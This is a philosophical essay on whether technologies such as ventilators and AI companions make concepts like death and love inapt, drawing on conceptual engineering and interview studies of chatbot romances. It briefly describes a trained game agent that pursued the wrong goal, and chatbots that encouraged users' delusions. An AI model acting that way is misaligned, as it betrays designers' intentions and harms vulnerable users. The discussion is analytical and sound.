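# Can new technology make concepts such as love, knowledge and autonomy inapt?

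## What concepts are, and how one could become inapt

A concept is what a person uses to sort things, for example to tell chairs from tables. Some philosophers of technology hold that a new technology can make a concept unfit for the purpose people use it for, and that people then have reason to revise the concept as well as their beliefs. Death is a common example. A ventilator can keep a body breathing after much else in it has failed, so hospitals need a more precise concept of death than the one they inherited. There are now similar arguments about love, because some people form romantic attachments to chatbots, and about knowledge and autonomy, because many people let software answer their questions and guide their choices. Whether these arguments succeed depends on what a concept is and what would count as its failure.

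### A wedding in Okayama

In October 2025 Yurina Noguchi, a 32-year-old call centre operator, held a wedding ceremony in Okayama, Japan, with Klaus, a persona she had built on ChatGPT and modelled on a video-game character. According to Reuters' *AI romance blooms as Japan woman weds virtual partner of her dreams* (2025), she wore augmented-reality glasses and mimed putting a ring on his finger, while a specialist in such weddings read out Klaus's AI-written speech ("you taught me love, Yurina"). Japanese law does not recognise the marriage. Noguchi says she developed feelings for Klaus and they are now a couple.

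Suppose a friend tells Noguchi that her relationship with Klaus, an AI, is not love. The friend may think she has the facts wrong. Ichiyo Habuchi, a sociologist at Hirosaki University, told Reuters that intimate relationships with people take patience, while a relationship with an AI takes none because it supplies exactly the communication its user wants. Noguchi says this isn't true in her case. She has instructed Klaus not to indulge her, and it now discourages her when she says she wants to skip work. Tait's *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (2026) describes a similar disagreement. Vera, a woman in Massachusetts, and a customised version of the chatbot Claude confessed their love for each other, and the chatbot wrote that the relationship made her feel seen. Ryan Boyd, a computational social scientist, says that this feeling comes entirely from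 the human side, because such models reflect information back and do not yet infer anything about the user's psychology.

Evidence can settle much of this question. A study of 17 people in relationships with AI systems, reported in The News International's *Can you really fall in love with an AI?* (2026), found patterns of intimacy, jealousy and break-up similar to those between humans. The sample is small, though, and the finding concerns only the human partners.

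The friend may also accept every fact and think only that "love" is the wrong word. Eklund's *Possible Limits of Conceptual Engineering* describes a test that the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed for such disputes. The two sides stop using the disputed word, restate their disagreement in other terms, and see whether any of it is left. Noguchi says that she is deeply attached to Klaus, and the friend agrees. The friend says that nothing in the software cares about Noguchi, and perhaps Noguchi agrees too. If they then have nothing left to disagree about, their dispute was only about the word.

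People who agree on the facts often still have something to disagree about. In *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, Thomasson points to arguments over whether synchronised swimming is really a sport and whether waterboarding is torture. People can agree about what the swimmers do, or what waterboarding does to a prisoner, and keep arguing because the answer has consequences. On her account they are arguing about how people should use the word, which the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation. Calling something "love" has consequences too. It can affect whether Noguchi's parents should be glad for her, whether a human admirer should keep his distance, and whether grief is in order if the company withdraws the model. Noguchi and her friend might agree on the facts and on present usage, and still disagree about whether people should go on settling such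 matters by asking "is it love?". Queloz (2025) observes in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* that a judgement can be true and well supported and still be criticised for the terms it uses.

One person's love for a chatbot is poor evidence that the concept of love has become inapt, and Noguchi's own words do not support that conclusion. She denies that hers is a "convenient relationship that requires no patience", so she is applying the familiar standard that love requires patience and claiming to meet it.

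### Word, concept, conception and thing

Fish illustrate the difference between a thing, a word and a concept more simply than love does. The thing is the animal itself. The word "fish" is English, but English and French speakers use the same concept when they classify a trout as a fish and an otter as something else. Philosophers write this concept in capitals, as FISH. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts and gives them a role in categorisation, inference, memory, learning and decision-making. Philosophers agree on little beyond that. A concept's extension, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses the term, is everything the concept is about, so the extension of FISH is every fish.

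A conception is a set of beliefs about what falls under a concept and why. An angler may think of fish as wary creatures that take bait at dusk, while a marine biologist thinks of their gills and ancestry. They can still share the concept of fish, since they pick out the same animals and can correct each other about them.

The distinction is harder to draw when a sailor of three centuries ago says that a whale is a fish. He may have the modern zoologist's concept and a false belief about whales. Or his word may express a broader concept, something like SEA CREATURE, in which case what he said was true. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, takes the older word in the broader way, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, but the sailor's sentence fits both readings. "Noguchi loves Klaus" also has two readings. A community that starts to say such things may have changed its mind about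 who or what a person can love, or it may have begun to use an old word for a new concept. More generally, Eklund points out that two conflicting theories can use the same concept and differ only about what falls under it.

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, lists mental representations, Platonic entities, patterns of behaviour and linguistic expressions among the candidates. On one view, a concept has its extension essentially, as a triangle has three sides. If so, nobody can revise a concept, and the zoologists only replaced one concept with another. Thomasson thinks that this view suits logic, where meanings must stay fixed while someone checks an argument, but that it is little use for studying how concepts change. She prefers to talk about words, as cultural artefacts with functions and rules of use. Eklund holds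 that the reasons for wanting a better concept are the same whether the result is the old concept altered or a new one in its place. That seems right, and it lets us talk about revising a concept without deciding whether the old one survives.

### Conceptual engineering and the function of a concept

Carnap argued in 1950 that scientists often need to replace an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one, a procedure he called explication. For example, the narrower concept FISH let biologists state generalisations that did not hold for everything covered by SEA CREATURE. He judged an explication by its precision and by how many laws it helped scientists formulate, and gave some weight to its simplicity and its closeness to the original concept. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not help with philosophical puzzles about everyday concepts, because replacing the everyday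 concept with a technical one usually changes the subject.

Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later extended the revision of concepts to social categories such as gender and race. She asked both what they are and what we want them to be, and worked towards an analysis of WOMAN in terms of oppression. Her aim was social justice, whereas Carnap's had been scientific laws. Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language* (2018) then treated conceptual engineering as a single field that assesses and improves deficient "representational devices", which include words as well as concepts. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, finds that definition too narrow, since engineers build new bridges as well as repairing old ones. He defines conceptual engineering as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. He also traces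 the name to Richard Creath's 1990 work on Carnap, some years before Simon Blackburn, who usually gets the credit, used it. Cappelen and Plunkett, in their introduction to Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), say that one can live with a defective concept, abandon it, improve it or replace it.

All of this presupposes some standard for calling a concept defective. Stokhof, who writes as an outsider to the field, asks where that standard comes from and who has the authority to apply it. It cannot come from the concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, alone. *Inferentialist conceptual engineering* (2022) points out that extensions are not better or worse in themselves; the set of all animals with gills, for example, is no better than the set of all sea creatures. Precision and consistency don't work as general standards either.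 Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that these virtues give people a reason to adopt a new concept only where they already want them, as scientists do. Elsewhere, the conceptual engineer has to look at the concept's function, meaning what having and using it does for its users.

The function of DEATH is fairly plain. Thomasson notes that people need the concept to know when they may stop medical treatment and when funerals and inheritance can begin. Marchiori (2025), in *Conceptual affordances*, states the general view that a concept is adequate to the extent that it fulfils its functions, so adequacy probably comes in degrees. It is harder to say which functions count. One might look at the history that led people to keep the concept, the intentions of those who introduced it, or its place in a wider system of practices, and these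 may give different answers. Marchiori reports a recent tendency to decide case by case. That is sensible, but it leaves a critic free to choose whichever function the concept doesn't fulfil.

Queloz (2026), in *Needs of the Mind*, proposes starting from what people now need from a concept. He argues that a concept's function reflects what it has been doing so far, while an upheaval can create needs that nobody planned for or noticed. He uses privacy to show how such needs arise from people's concerns, capacities and circumstances together. His aim is adaptation, which keeps concepts suited to a changed situation, whereas Haslanger's is amelioration, which makes them better than they were. Most arguments from technology call for adaptation, since they start from a concept that used to work.

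Talk of functions can sound wrong when the concept is LOVE, because someone who values love for its usefulness seems to have missed the point of it. In *Reasons of Love and Conceptual Good-for-Nothings*, Queloz considers the general objection that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for using a concept, and concludes that it is misplaced. The objection does look much weaker against the concept of love than against the feeling, since one can ask what people gain from being able to tell love from infatuation or good manners without supposing that anyone loves in order to gain it.

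### Four complaints about a concept

The most familiar complaint about concepts is that their boundaries are unclear. Nobody can say exactly when affection becomes love, for example. But vagueness can be just what people need, as Queloz argues in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*. A couple who have recently met may be glad that LOVE has no sharp boundary. Vagueness becomes a failure when a concept's purpose requires a sharp boundary, as happened with DEATH. Thomasson writes that with artificial respiration and organ transplants available, the concept has to be far more precise to serve its old purpose well.

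A concept does not become inapt merely because hardly anything satisfies it any more. In a town where nearly everyone lies, HONEST would apply to almost nobody, but the fault would be the residents', and they would need the concept as much as ever to pick out the one shopkeeper whose word is good, to reproach the others, and to give their children something to aim at. Even a concept that applies to nothing can have a use. Paul Edwards, in an argument that Thomasson recounts, held that people are free only if they are responsible, that they are responsible only if they originally chose their own characters, and that nobody ever has. If he is right, FREE WILL is empty, but he needed the concept to say so and to tell people to stop blaming one another. Likewise, if software left very few people autonomous, we would have a reason to want autonomy back, but not yet a reason to drop AUTONOMY.

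A concept's emptiness is a problem when its users rely on it to have instances. Thomas Jefferson and many of his contemporaries took RACE to pick out natural kinds of people, from which one could draw inferences. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah showed that it picked out no such kinds.

Some concepts harm people while working exactly as intended. Lawmakers once used "quadroon" and "octoroon" to run finely graded systems of racial discrimination. The concepts served that purpose well, but the purpose itself is objectionable. Thomasson therefore lists concepts whose function nobody should endorse separately from concepts that fail in their function. A merely misleading concept is harder to classify. If people use it to draw certain conclusions and those conclusions are repeatedly false, it fails in its function. If they use it for something else, they may only need to use it carefully.

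The remaining complaint, which is central to the argument about technology, is that a concept no longer serves its purpose. In this strict sense, a concept is inapt when people who know the relevant facts and apply it correctly still find that it does not serve the purpose they use it for. This definition excludes failures caused by ignorance or carelessness. Inaptness is also relative to a purpose. SEA CREATURE did not suit the biologists' purposes, but a cook planning a seafood menu can still use it.

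The words "no longer" also matter, because Thomasson separates concepts that could never do what people wanted them to do, as a discovery may show, from concepts that stopped being able to because the world changed. Jefferson's RACE is an example of the first kind, and DEATH, which worked tolerably until medicine changed, is an example of the second. Anyone who blames a technology for a concept's failure has to show that the concept worked before the technology changed things.

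This is a demanding test for LOVE. People use the concept partly to tell whose care they can count on. Months of warm, attentive conversation used to be decent evidence of care, and chatbots have weakened that evidence. But this is a problem with the evidence, and people need LOVE, or something close to it, even to describe the problem. A better argument that LOVE has become inapt would need cases where everyone knows what each party feels and does, and where people treat the couple wrongly whether or not they call the relationship love.

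Some critics hold that technology will not make concepts such as love, knowledge or autonomy inapt, because it changes only what people believe about these things. On their view, what looks like a failing concept is a new conception of the same concept. Others hold that some concepts are so basic that a thinker who has them could never rationally revise or replace them, however the practices around them change. Thomas Hofweber, whose work Eklund discusses, calls these concepts inescapable.

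## How a new technology stops a concept from working

Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, a dying patient's breathing, heartbeat and consciousness all stopped for good within minutes of one another. The concept of death could rest on all three, and doctors did not have to ask which one made a patient dead. The ventilator, which pumps air into the lungs of people who cannot breathe for themselves, made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after brain activity had stopped. By the 1960s hospitals had patients in this condition, and the signs that doctors had always used conflicted about whether they were dead.

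Other concepts also depend on features that have so far occurred together. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, give the example of birth, which has always involved two living beings. If an artificial womb ever carries a foetus to term, the baby will come out of a device instead of a mother. They also discuss democracy. Public debate about a country's affairs used to take place mostly among its own citizens, but social media have let people from other countries join in.

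The process has roughly four steps. People apply a concept by relying on features that always occur together, so they don't have to say which ones matter. A new technology then produces cases that have some of these features but not others. People disagree about whether the concept applies to the new cases, or cannot decide. Eventually they do something about the problem.

Machine-learning systems can fail in a similar way. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end, because nothing in its training had distinguished reaching the coin from going right. Unlike the doctors, who knew they had a problem, the program did not detect the ambiguity. AI safety researchers working on concept extrapolation look for ways to make systems detect such ambiguities and resolve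 them as their designers would want.

### When users stall

Many technologies change a practice without confusing anybody. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, contrasts the ventilator with the refrigerator, taking both examples from the bioethicist Robert Baker. Refrigerators ended ice deliveries, but nobody wondered whether keeping food fresh still required a daily block of ice. Ventilators, however, left doctors unsure what their duty of care required. A doctor who switched off the machine might be killing the patient, letting him die, or turning off equipment attached to a corpse. The family did not know whether to begin mourning. Other lives also depended on the answer, because the machine kept the patient's organs fit for transplant.

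Philip Nickel and two colleagues attribute such episodes to uncertainty. People no longer have enough reason to settle a question about what they owe to whom, and the discomfort leads them to inquire. Lane objects that this describes healthy moral and scientific argument. Scientists defend rival theories for years, at some risk to their careers, and this often improves the theories.

Lane thinks a disruption removes the agreement that makes argument possible. Two doctors in 1930 might have disagreed about whether a man pulled from a river was dead, but they would have agreed that a heartbeat settled it. In 1960, doctors treating a patient on a ventilator could agree on every reading and still not know what would settle whether the patient was dead, and more tests would not have helped. Following the philosopher Guido Löhr, Lane holds that a community has to resolve such a matter together,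 though he adds that "decision" may be too deliberate a word for how people sometimes come to recognise a new classification.

Samuela Marchiori and Kevin Scharp also doubt that uncertainty is central to disruption, and they give good counterexamples. In 2011 physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and for a while nobody knew whether to describe them that way. The cause was a badly attached cable, and nothing was wrong with anyone's concepts. Astronomers who expected to find planets around other stars had no such uncertainty. By definition a planet orbited the sun, so they knew they needed a new concept and introduced EXOPLANET. Marchiori and Scharp therefore define a disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of concepts or a whole conceptual scheme.

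Lane admits that his account cannot explain how a technology causes the loss of agreement, so it cannot be used to forecast the next case. The separation of features is not enough by itself to cause that loss. Nickel and his colleagues imagine a world in which people urge one another to be chaste one year, get the contraceptive pill the next, and adjust. The same pill could leave another community arguing for decades.

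### Gaps, overlaps and conflicts

Löhr and Jeroen Hopster distinguish three kinds of disruption, which Hopster and colleagues apply to robots. In one, a gap, no existing concept suits the new thing. For example, some people think that an intelligent robot deserves moral consideration, but it resembles neither of the usual models, a reflective adult and an animal that can suffer. In another, an overlap, two mutually exclusive concepts both seem to fit, as ALIVE and LIFELESS do for a robot that moves and responds like an animal.

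A misalignment is harder to notice, because the concept seems to fit and people see only on reflection that using it works against their values. Hopster and Löhr's example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Critics replied that the letter described such systems as if they had agency, and so drew attention away from the companies that should be held responsible for them.

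Marchiori and Scharp keep the category of gaps, rename overlaps "conflicts" and leave misalignments for later work. They change the name because concepts can overlap without causing a problem, as BROWN and DOG do when both apply to a brown dog. In a conflict, a known fact is inconsistent with principles that belong to a concept. A principle belongs to a concept, in their sense, if you would suspect that anyone who denied it was using the word differently. For example, if someone seriously told you that dogs are not animals, you would wonder what they meant by "dog". Such a principle can still be false. Our everyday concept of time includes the assumption that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer. Physics has refuted this, but the concept still works for everyday purposes such as catching trains.

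PLANET is their best example of a conflict. People assumed there were only a few planets, but better instruments revealed many bodies like Pluto in the outer solar system, with hundreds more expected. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Pluto has not done. This redefinition removed the conflict but opened a gap, because Pluto and similar bodies now had no category of their own, so the astronomers introduced DWARF PLANET.

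Marchiori and Scharp also classify disruptions by level and severity. A disruption may affect one concept, a cluster such as LIFE and DEATH, or a whole conceptual scheme that has no place for something new. Disruption often spreads. For example, if a robot makes people unsure about PERSON, they may become unsure about AGENCY and then about RESPONSIBILITY.

The severity of a disruption depends on how urgently people need a conceptual change. A mild disruption confuses nobody, as when engineers invent something that needs a name. In a moderate disruption, people can manage for a time with the concepts they have. When newspapers began to use photographs to expose private lives in the nineteenth century, victims could complain in terms of dignity, liberty or confidentiality until they had a concept of privacy. In a severe disruption, people cannot manage with their existing concepts even for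 a time. The ventilator is the standard case, because nobody could get by with calling a patient both alive and dead.

These kinds differ in how strongly they support the claim that a concept has become inapt, in the sense of no longer serving its purpose. A gap is weak evidence, because every existing concept may still serve its purpose. PLANET, for example, was not faulty just because people also needed EXOPLANET. A conflict is better evidence, since the concept's users have been relying on something false, though the example of simultaneity suggests that they can sometimes keep using the concept anyway. In cases of misalignment, Hopster and colleagues say, the conceptual scheme goes on functioning fluently, and if so it is hard to see what has been interrupted. Someone who complains of a misalignment needs a moral argument and may be right, but the complaint is closer to the objection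 to "octoroon" than to the objection to the old concept of death.

It is not always clear whether a case is a gap or an overlap. Hopster and colleagues accept that people may classify the same case differently. For example, Hopster has described the ventilator case as an overlap, while Löhr has described it as a gap.

### Brain death

In 1957 a group of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII whether a patient was dead if only artificial respiration kept his blood circulating. The Pope referred the question back to the medical profession. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School answered it by introducing the concept of brain death. According to van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, the committee designed the concept for a few well-defined purposes. It was meant to guide the treatment of comatose patients and to settle when surgeons could take organs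 for transplant, since taking them from someone still alive was illegal and widely thought immoral.

Marchiori and Scharp hold that the concept DEATH itself changed. Before the ventilator, in their reconstruction, a person was dead if and only if he was not breathing on his own, but doctors also treated anyone with an obvious heartbeat as not dead. A ventilated patient whose heart was beating could therefore be both dead and not dead. Experts removed this contradiction by tying DEATH to the loss of brain activity. They then needed another concept, BRAIN DEATH, to pick out people who had no brain activity but whose hearts still beat. These people are the best organ donors, because organs deteriorate quickly once the heart stops.

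Marchiori and Scharp say that they are simplifying the history, and one step in their account looks odd. If DEATH already meant the loss of brain activity, these patients were already classified as dead. The gap can only have been the lack of a finer category, one that distinguished these patients from other dead people.

Van de Poel thinks the committee succeeded because it left the everyday concept of death alone. Its report offered no general theory of life or death. Gary Belkin, who has studied its history, says it "outlined the permission granted by an irreversible coma". Doctors could therefore accept the new concept without first agreeing on what death is. Van de Poel says that if any older concept changed, it was the concept of death that professionals use for certain medical and legal purposes, and the committee had not set out to change even that. He adds that brain death quickly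 gained broad acceptance, but that people who read the report as redefining death in general were much less enthusiastic about it. Hopster and Löhr similarly say that the new concept let people go on applying LIFE and DEATH as before.

The separation cannot have been as clean as van de Poel suggests. The committee's report begins by stating that its main purpose is to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death, which goes beyond a rule about ventilators. Brain death could help the surgeons only if brain-dead patients were dead. If the committee had said only that such patients would never wake up, a surgeon who removed a beating heart would still have been killing someone. So people had to be able to infer "dead" from "brain-dead", in the sense of "dead" that matters to homicide law, undertakers and families.

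Van de Poel is right, however, that nobody had to rethink the other cases. A man whose heart stops at home is dead by the same signs as in 1900. DEATH seems to have acquired a new criterion for use in one setting and otherwise stayed as it was. Brain death therefore shows that a technology can make even a very basic concept fail in a narrow range of cases. It is much weaker evidence that a technology could make such a concept fail in all cases.

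### Adaptation, and four ways to respond

Most writers on conceptual engineering assume that its aim is amelioration, or improving concepts. Hopster and Löhr argue that where technology causes the trouble, the usual aim is adaptation, which keeps a set of concepts working. The concept BRAIN DEATH left doctors better equipped in 1970 than in 1960, but no better equipped than in 1940, when nobody had any use for it. Haslanger's proposal for WOMAN is different, since she thinks something was wrong with the concept all along. Hopster and Löhr grant that adaptation can involve some improvement and can also mean defending a concept against pressure to change it.

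Adaptation makes sense as an aim only if the old arrangement was worth keeping. Hopster and colleagues say that in the 1960s most people stopped finding concepts such as purity and chastity useful, and that trust, openness, commitment and respect suited modern relationships better. They name contraceptives as one cause, along with secularisation and individualism, so it is hard to say how much the pill did alone. Someone whose aim was to adapt would have looked for a version of CHASTITY to suit the pill, and might not have asked whether anyone needed one. Lane says more generally that a disruption can lead people to see that what they took for normal was wrong, as many did about their attitudes to homosexuality.

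Suppose a concept's users have relied on two features, A and B, that always went together, and a new technology disrupts the concept by producing a case with A but not B. They can keep the concept as it is and say that the case does not fall under it. They can extend the concept so that A is enough. They can split it into two concepts, one for each feature. Or they can replace it with something else that serves the same purposes.

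Refusing to extend DEATH to the patient on the ventilator means saying that he is alive until his heart stops. Families can easily understand this, but transplant surgeons then need a justification for taking organs from living patients. Extending DEATH means saying that he has died, and asking his family to believe it while his body is still warm. Hospitals could also split DEATH into one concept for the brain and another for the circulation, with different legal consequences for each. The philosopher Jennifer Nado, whom van de Poel quotes, recommends something like this for any concept that serves many purposes, because it probably serves none of them well. Replacing DEATH would mean asking separately when doctors may stop treatment, when surgeons may operate and when relatives may hold a funeral, and the answers would not all depend on a single event.

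Actual responses are often mixtures. On Marchiori and Scharp's account, medicine extended DEATH and then added a concept for the new cases, while van de Poel describes something closer to a split. Refusing new cases can change a concept as much as admitting them. Astronomers refused to count hundreds of new bodies as planets, but this required a tighter definition, which excluded Pluto after decades of its being counted as a planet.

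### Who says what a concept is for

Which response is best depends on what people need the concept to do, and they may disagree about that. The Harvard committee was thinking of what doctors and surgeons needed. Widows might have started with mourning and the need for a moment after which nobody expects the patient to come back.

A similar difficulty arises in a case that van de Poel describes. Herman Veluwenkamp, writing about self-driving cars, gives CONTROL two functions, to reduce the risk that people impose on others and to help assign responsibility. He finds that these functions are not served well by the usual understanding of control as the ability to influence an outcome. He proposes a more demanding understanding, on which the car must respond to human reasons. Van de Poel remarks in a footnote that the concept also seems to guide the car's designers, a function that Veluwenkamp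 does not list. If that function were included, a different understanding of control might serve the full set best.

Philosophers have tried to make the choice of functions less arbitrary. Jared Riggs proposes considering only what matters about the concept in a particular inquiry, and Sigurd Jorem whatever people use it for. Cappelen rejects the approach altogether. Riggs and Jorem leave open whose inquiry or whose use matters.

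Queloz's proposal to start from needs helps in one respect, because neither a committee nor a family can settle what it needs just by stating its goals. Queloz thinks people have to stand back from the concept to discover these needs. He compares a concept to a lens, which people usually look through but can also look at. A doctor looks through the lens when asking whether a patient is dead, and looks at it when asking why hospitals need to call anyone dead. But people who stand back from a concept may still see different needs, and Queloz's method does not determine who should prevail if the surgeon and the widow disagree about what they need.

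Sometimes neither side of a conflict should prevail. In *Reasons of Love and Conceptual Good-for-Nothings*, Queloz recounts a debate about liberty and equality between Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams. Dworkin wanted a concept of liberty that could not conflict with equality, because he thought concepts were better when they fit together. Williams replied that people care about both liberty and equality and that these concerns do conflict, so a concept that hides the conflict does not help them. Queloz agrees with Williams. If they are right, finding that two concepts conflict is not by itself a reason to repair them. A definition under which the surgeon's and the family's needs could not clash might be tidy, but both would still have those needs.

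One could still object that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for keeping a concept, even if everyone agreed on what the concept was for. Queloz attributes this objection partly to confusing a concept with the thing it is about. Knowledge is useful to any creature that must find food and avoid danger, but a solitary species might not need the concept of knowledge, which is useful to creatures who talk and share information. So someone can value the concept for its usefulness without valuing knowledge itself only for its usefulness, which Queloz calls "instrumentality without instrumental mentality".

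Queloz draws on the philosopher Susan Wolf to identify another source of the objection. Many people assume that every reason is either moral or self-interested, so they conclude that using a concept because it is useful must be selfish. Wolf points out that people do many things out of love for a person or a pursuit. Philosophers, for example, keep using concepts that nobody else wants, neither from duty nor for gain. Queloz counts such reasons of love among our strongest reasons for using particular concepts. He allows that people may even value a concept for its own sake, as they value a poem, provided we can see how valuing it connects with something human beings care about, such as understanding the world.

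This is a good reply, but it works better for some concepts than others. A cat can know where the mouse is without having a concept of knowledge, but nobody can make a promise without some idea of what a promise is. If people gave up the concept PROMISE, they would also give up promising, so whatever makes promises valuable is a reason to keep the concept. For such concepts, one cannot judge the usefulness of the concept separately from the value of what it refers to.

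### Philosophical vertigo

Each case so far concerns one concept or a few related ones. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, suggest that AI is now unsettling many concepts at once, including PERSON, MACHINE, CONSCIOUSNESS, EVIDENCE, EXPERTISE and CONSENT. Thomas Pollak and Hamilton Morrin study psychosis at King's College London, and Murray Shanahan is a computer scientist at Imperial College London. They describe a disorientation with three components: people revise their ideas of what kinds of things exist, stop agreeing on whom or what to believe, and feel that everything is urgent because something enormous is about to happen.

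They propose two pathways to this condition. The public pathway can affect people who don't use AI. Their example is an imaginary household that has never tried a chatbot but hears advertisements for artificial companions, warnings about faked voices and news of machines doing weeks of work in seconds. In the private pathway, conversation with a chatbot that is warm, remembers its user and always has an answer may change what the user believes and, gradually, how the user forms beliefs. The two could reinforce each other, since a person who has heard serious people debate whether machines are conscious may be more willing to treat a chatbot as an authority or a friend.

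These are hypotheses, and Pollak and colleagues often label them as such. They report no measurement of philosophical vertigo. They treat clinical cases, in which chatbots have encouraged or even suggested delusions, as the visible extreme of something milder and much more common, but nobody has yet shown that the milder condition is that widespread. The evidence they cite is mostly about related questions. In one poll, for example, about a tenth of adults said that AI was already conscious, but they could have formed a new belief about machines without changing their concept of consciousness. Pollak and colleagues write that it can be hard to tell whether our concepts have changed, or the things they refer to, or our criteria for applying them.

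They also disclose that Shanahan is an employee and shareholder of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that Pollak and Morrin have received grant funding from OpenAI to study psychological harms associated with AI. These interests do not all favor the same conclusions.

Pollak and colleagues do not expect technical explanations to cure the condition, because people respond socially to computers even when they know how the computers work. They recommend "philosophical corrigibility", borrowing a term from AI safety, where a corrigible system tolerates correction by its operators. A philosophically corrigible person holds beliefs firmly enough to act on them and knows what would lead her to revise them. She can also recognise when a disagreement comes from two reasonable views rather than a mistake. Pollak and colleagues want everyone to learn this, and they cite studies in which philosophy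 lessons improved schoolchildren's critical thinking and advance warnings made people less susceptible to online falsehoods. Those results are encouraging, but they concern reasoning and false claims, and they do not show that the same training would help someone whose concepts had stopped working.

Pollak and colleagues say that philosophical corrigibility has to operate through the individual, but Lane thinks that only a community can restore its shared judgement once a disruption has destroyed it. The history of brain death supports Lane's view. A doctor in 1960 might have known what would change his mind about a patient on a ventilator, but he also needed a rule that other doctors, the courts and the patient's family would accept.

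## Love and marriage

To decide whether LOVE covers a woman's attachment to a chatbot, we have to start from what people already take love to require, because there is no equivalent of the Harvard committee on brain death to settle the question by a rule. Philosophers have several theories about these requirements.

### What love requires

Bennett Helm's entry on love in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins by distinguishing three uses of the word. Someone who loves chocolate just likes it very much, and someone who loves doing philosophy values it as part of who she is. To love a wife, a child or a friend is, roughly, to care about another person as the person she is. Philosophers call this personal love, and it is the kind in dispute. Yurina Noguchi, who held a wedding with the ChatGPT persona Klaus, could say uncontroversially that she loves ChatGPT the way she loves chocolate.

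Union theorists hold that two people love each other when they come to form a "we". Robert Nozick, for example, thought that lovers pool their well-being, so that one's misfortune is also the other's, and that they give up some of their right to decide things alone. Union therefore requires two parties with interests and choices of their own. Helm, in *Personal Love and Intimacy*, objects that standard theories understand closeness in tacitly egocentric terms. He describes it instead as identifying with another person through emotions, such as pride and shame, that focus on that person.

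Harry Frankfurt thought that love is basically a disinterested concern for the beloved's good. His favourite example was parents' love for small children, which is love even if the children don't love them back. But his theory requires the beloved to have a good, meaning that things can go better or worse for it.

Niko Kolodny proposed that to love someone is to value both her and one's relationship with her, and to see that relationship as a reason for caring about her. On this view, love requires a shared history. The view explains why a man does not transfer his love to a stranger who is wittier than his wife, but it does not easily explain unrequited love, where there is hardly any relationship to value.

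Most of these philosophers think that love is for a particular individual. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* contrasts losing a beloved with losing a book. Another copy often makes up for the loss of the book completely, but a grieving lover cannot just get another beloved. In *Love and History*, Grau argues that nobody can properly understand love's historical character without appreciating that the beloved is irreplaceable.

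One person can love another without being loved back, though most people want mutual love from a partner. So someone who asks whether Noguchi and Klaus's relationship is love may be asking whether Noguchi loves Klaus, whether Klaus loves Noguchi, or whether they love each other, and the answers could differ.

### Testing an AI companion

Two recent interview studies describe such attachments in detail. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, spoke to 16 people who had AI partners when they were between 18 and 25. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, spoke to 30 people, mostly young women, found through a Chinese social media platform.

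Some of these people showed little concern for their companions. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he said what he wanted and did not really ask how his companion felt. A woman in the Chinese study enjoyed bullying hers until it apologised, and compared it to a host hired at a bar. Frankfurt would not count this as love, even if the companions were human. Others were considerate. One stopped giving her companion written instructions because it felt like bullying him, and another wanted to treat hers as more of an equal so that he would not suffer.

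Concern of this sort may have no proper object, because perhaps nothing can go well or badly for the software. That alone does not show that the user's feeling isn't love. The victim of a romance fraud may love a soldier whom the fraudster made up, and his friends would say that he had fallen in love, not that he only thought he had. But the victim believes that the soldier exists, and his love rarely survives learning that the soldier doesn't. Many users of AI companions already know that their companion is software. One told Pang and colleagues that she knew her companion was "just a server sitting somewhere", though the butterflies in her stomach were real. If she really believes that nobody is there to benefit, it is hard to see how she could be concerned for her companion's good. If she half believes that somebody is there, she is closer to the fraud victim, except that nobody yet knows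 whether she is wrong.

Relationships with AI companions more clearly fail to be unions. An AI companion without interests has nothing to pool, and most users keep the right to decide everything. One user described herself as a director with absolute control, who rewrote her companion's lines when he departed from the story. Another said that she could turn the relationship on or off whenever she liked. Six of the 30 users had deleted their instructions to treat the companion as independent. They gave up control, but the companion did not gain any, because a persona without a user's instructions still depends on its maker's training.

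The condition of particularity is harder to apply. Users do care about a particular companion. After a software update, one woman wondered whether her partner was still himself or "just another AI model that had inherited these memories". Another felt as if a customer service representative were wearing her lover's face. But if a fault deleted Klaus and Noguchi restored him from a saved file of instructions and conversations, she would probably say that Klaus was back. A widow given an exact duplicate of her husband would have good reason to say that her husband was still dead. Klaus seems particular in the way that a novel is. No other novel can replace it for someone who cherishes it, but it can exist in many copies at once. A user can therefore value her companion as an individual even though nobody can say whether that individual is the model, the persona or the record of their conversations.

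AI companions fail to share a history with their users partly for technical reasons. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study stopped telling his companion about quarrels with his mother because the companion kept losing track and he had to explain everything again. Better memory would solve that problem. A woman ended her relationship partly because her companion could discuss a film only by searching the web for things to say about it. A camera might let the companion take in the film as it played, but she complained that her companion "wasn't experiencing it". Whether an AI system can return love also depends on whether it experiences anything.

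### Could a robot love someone back?

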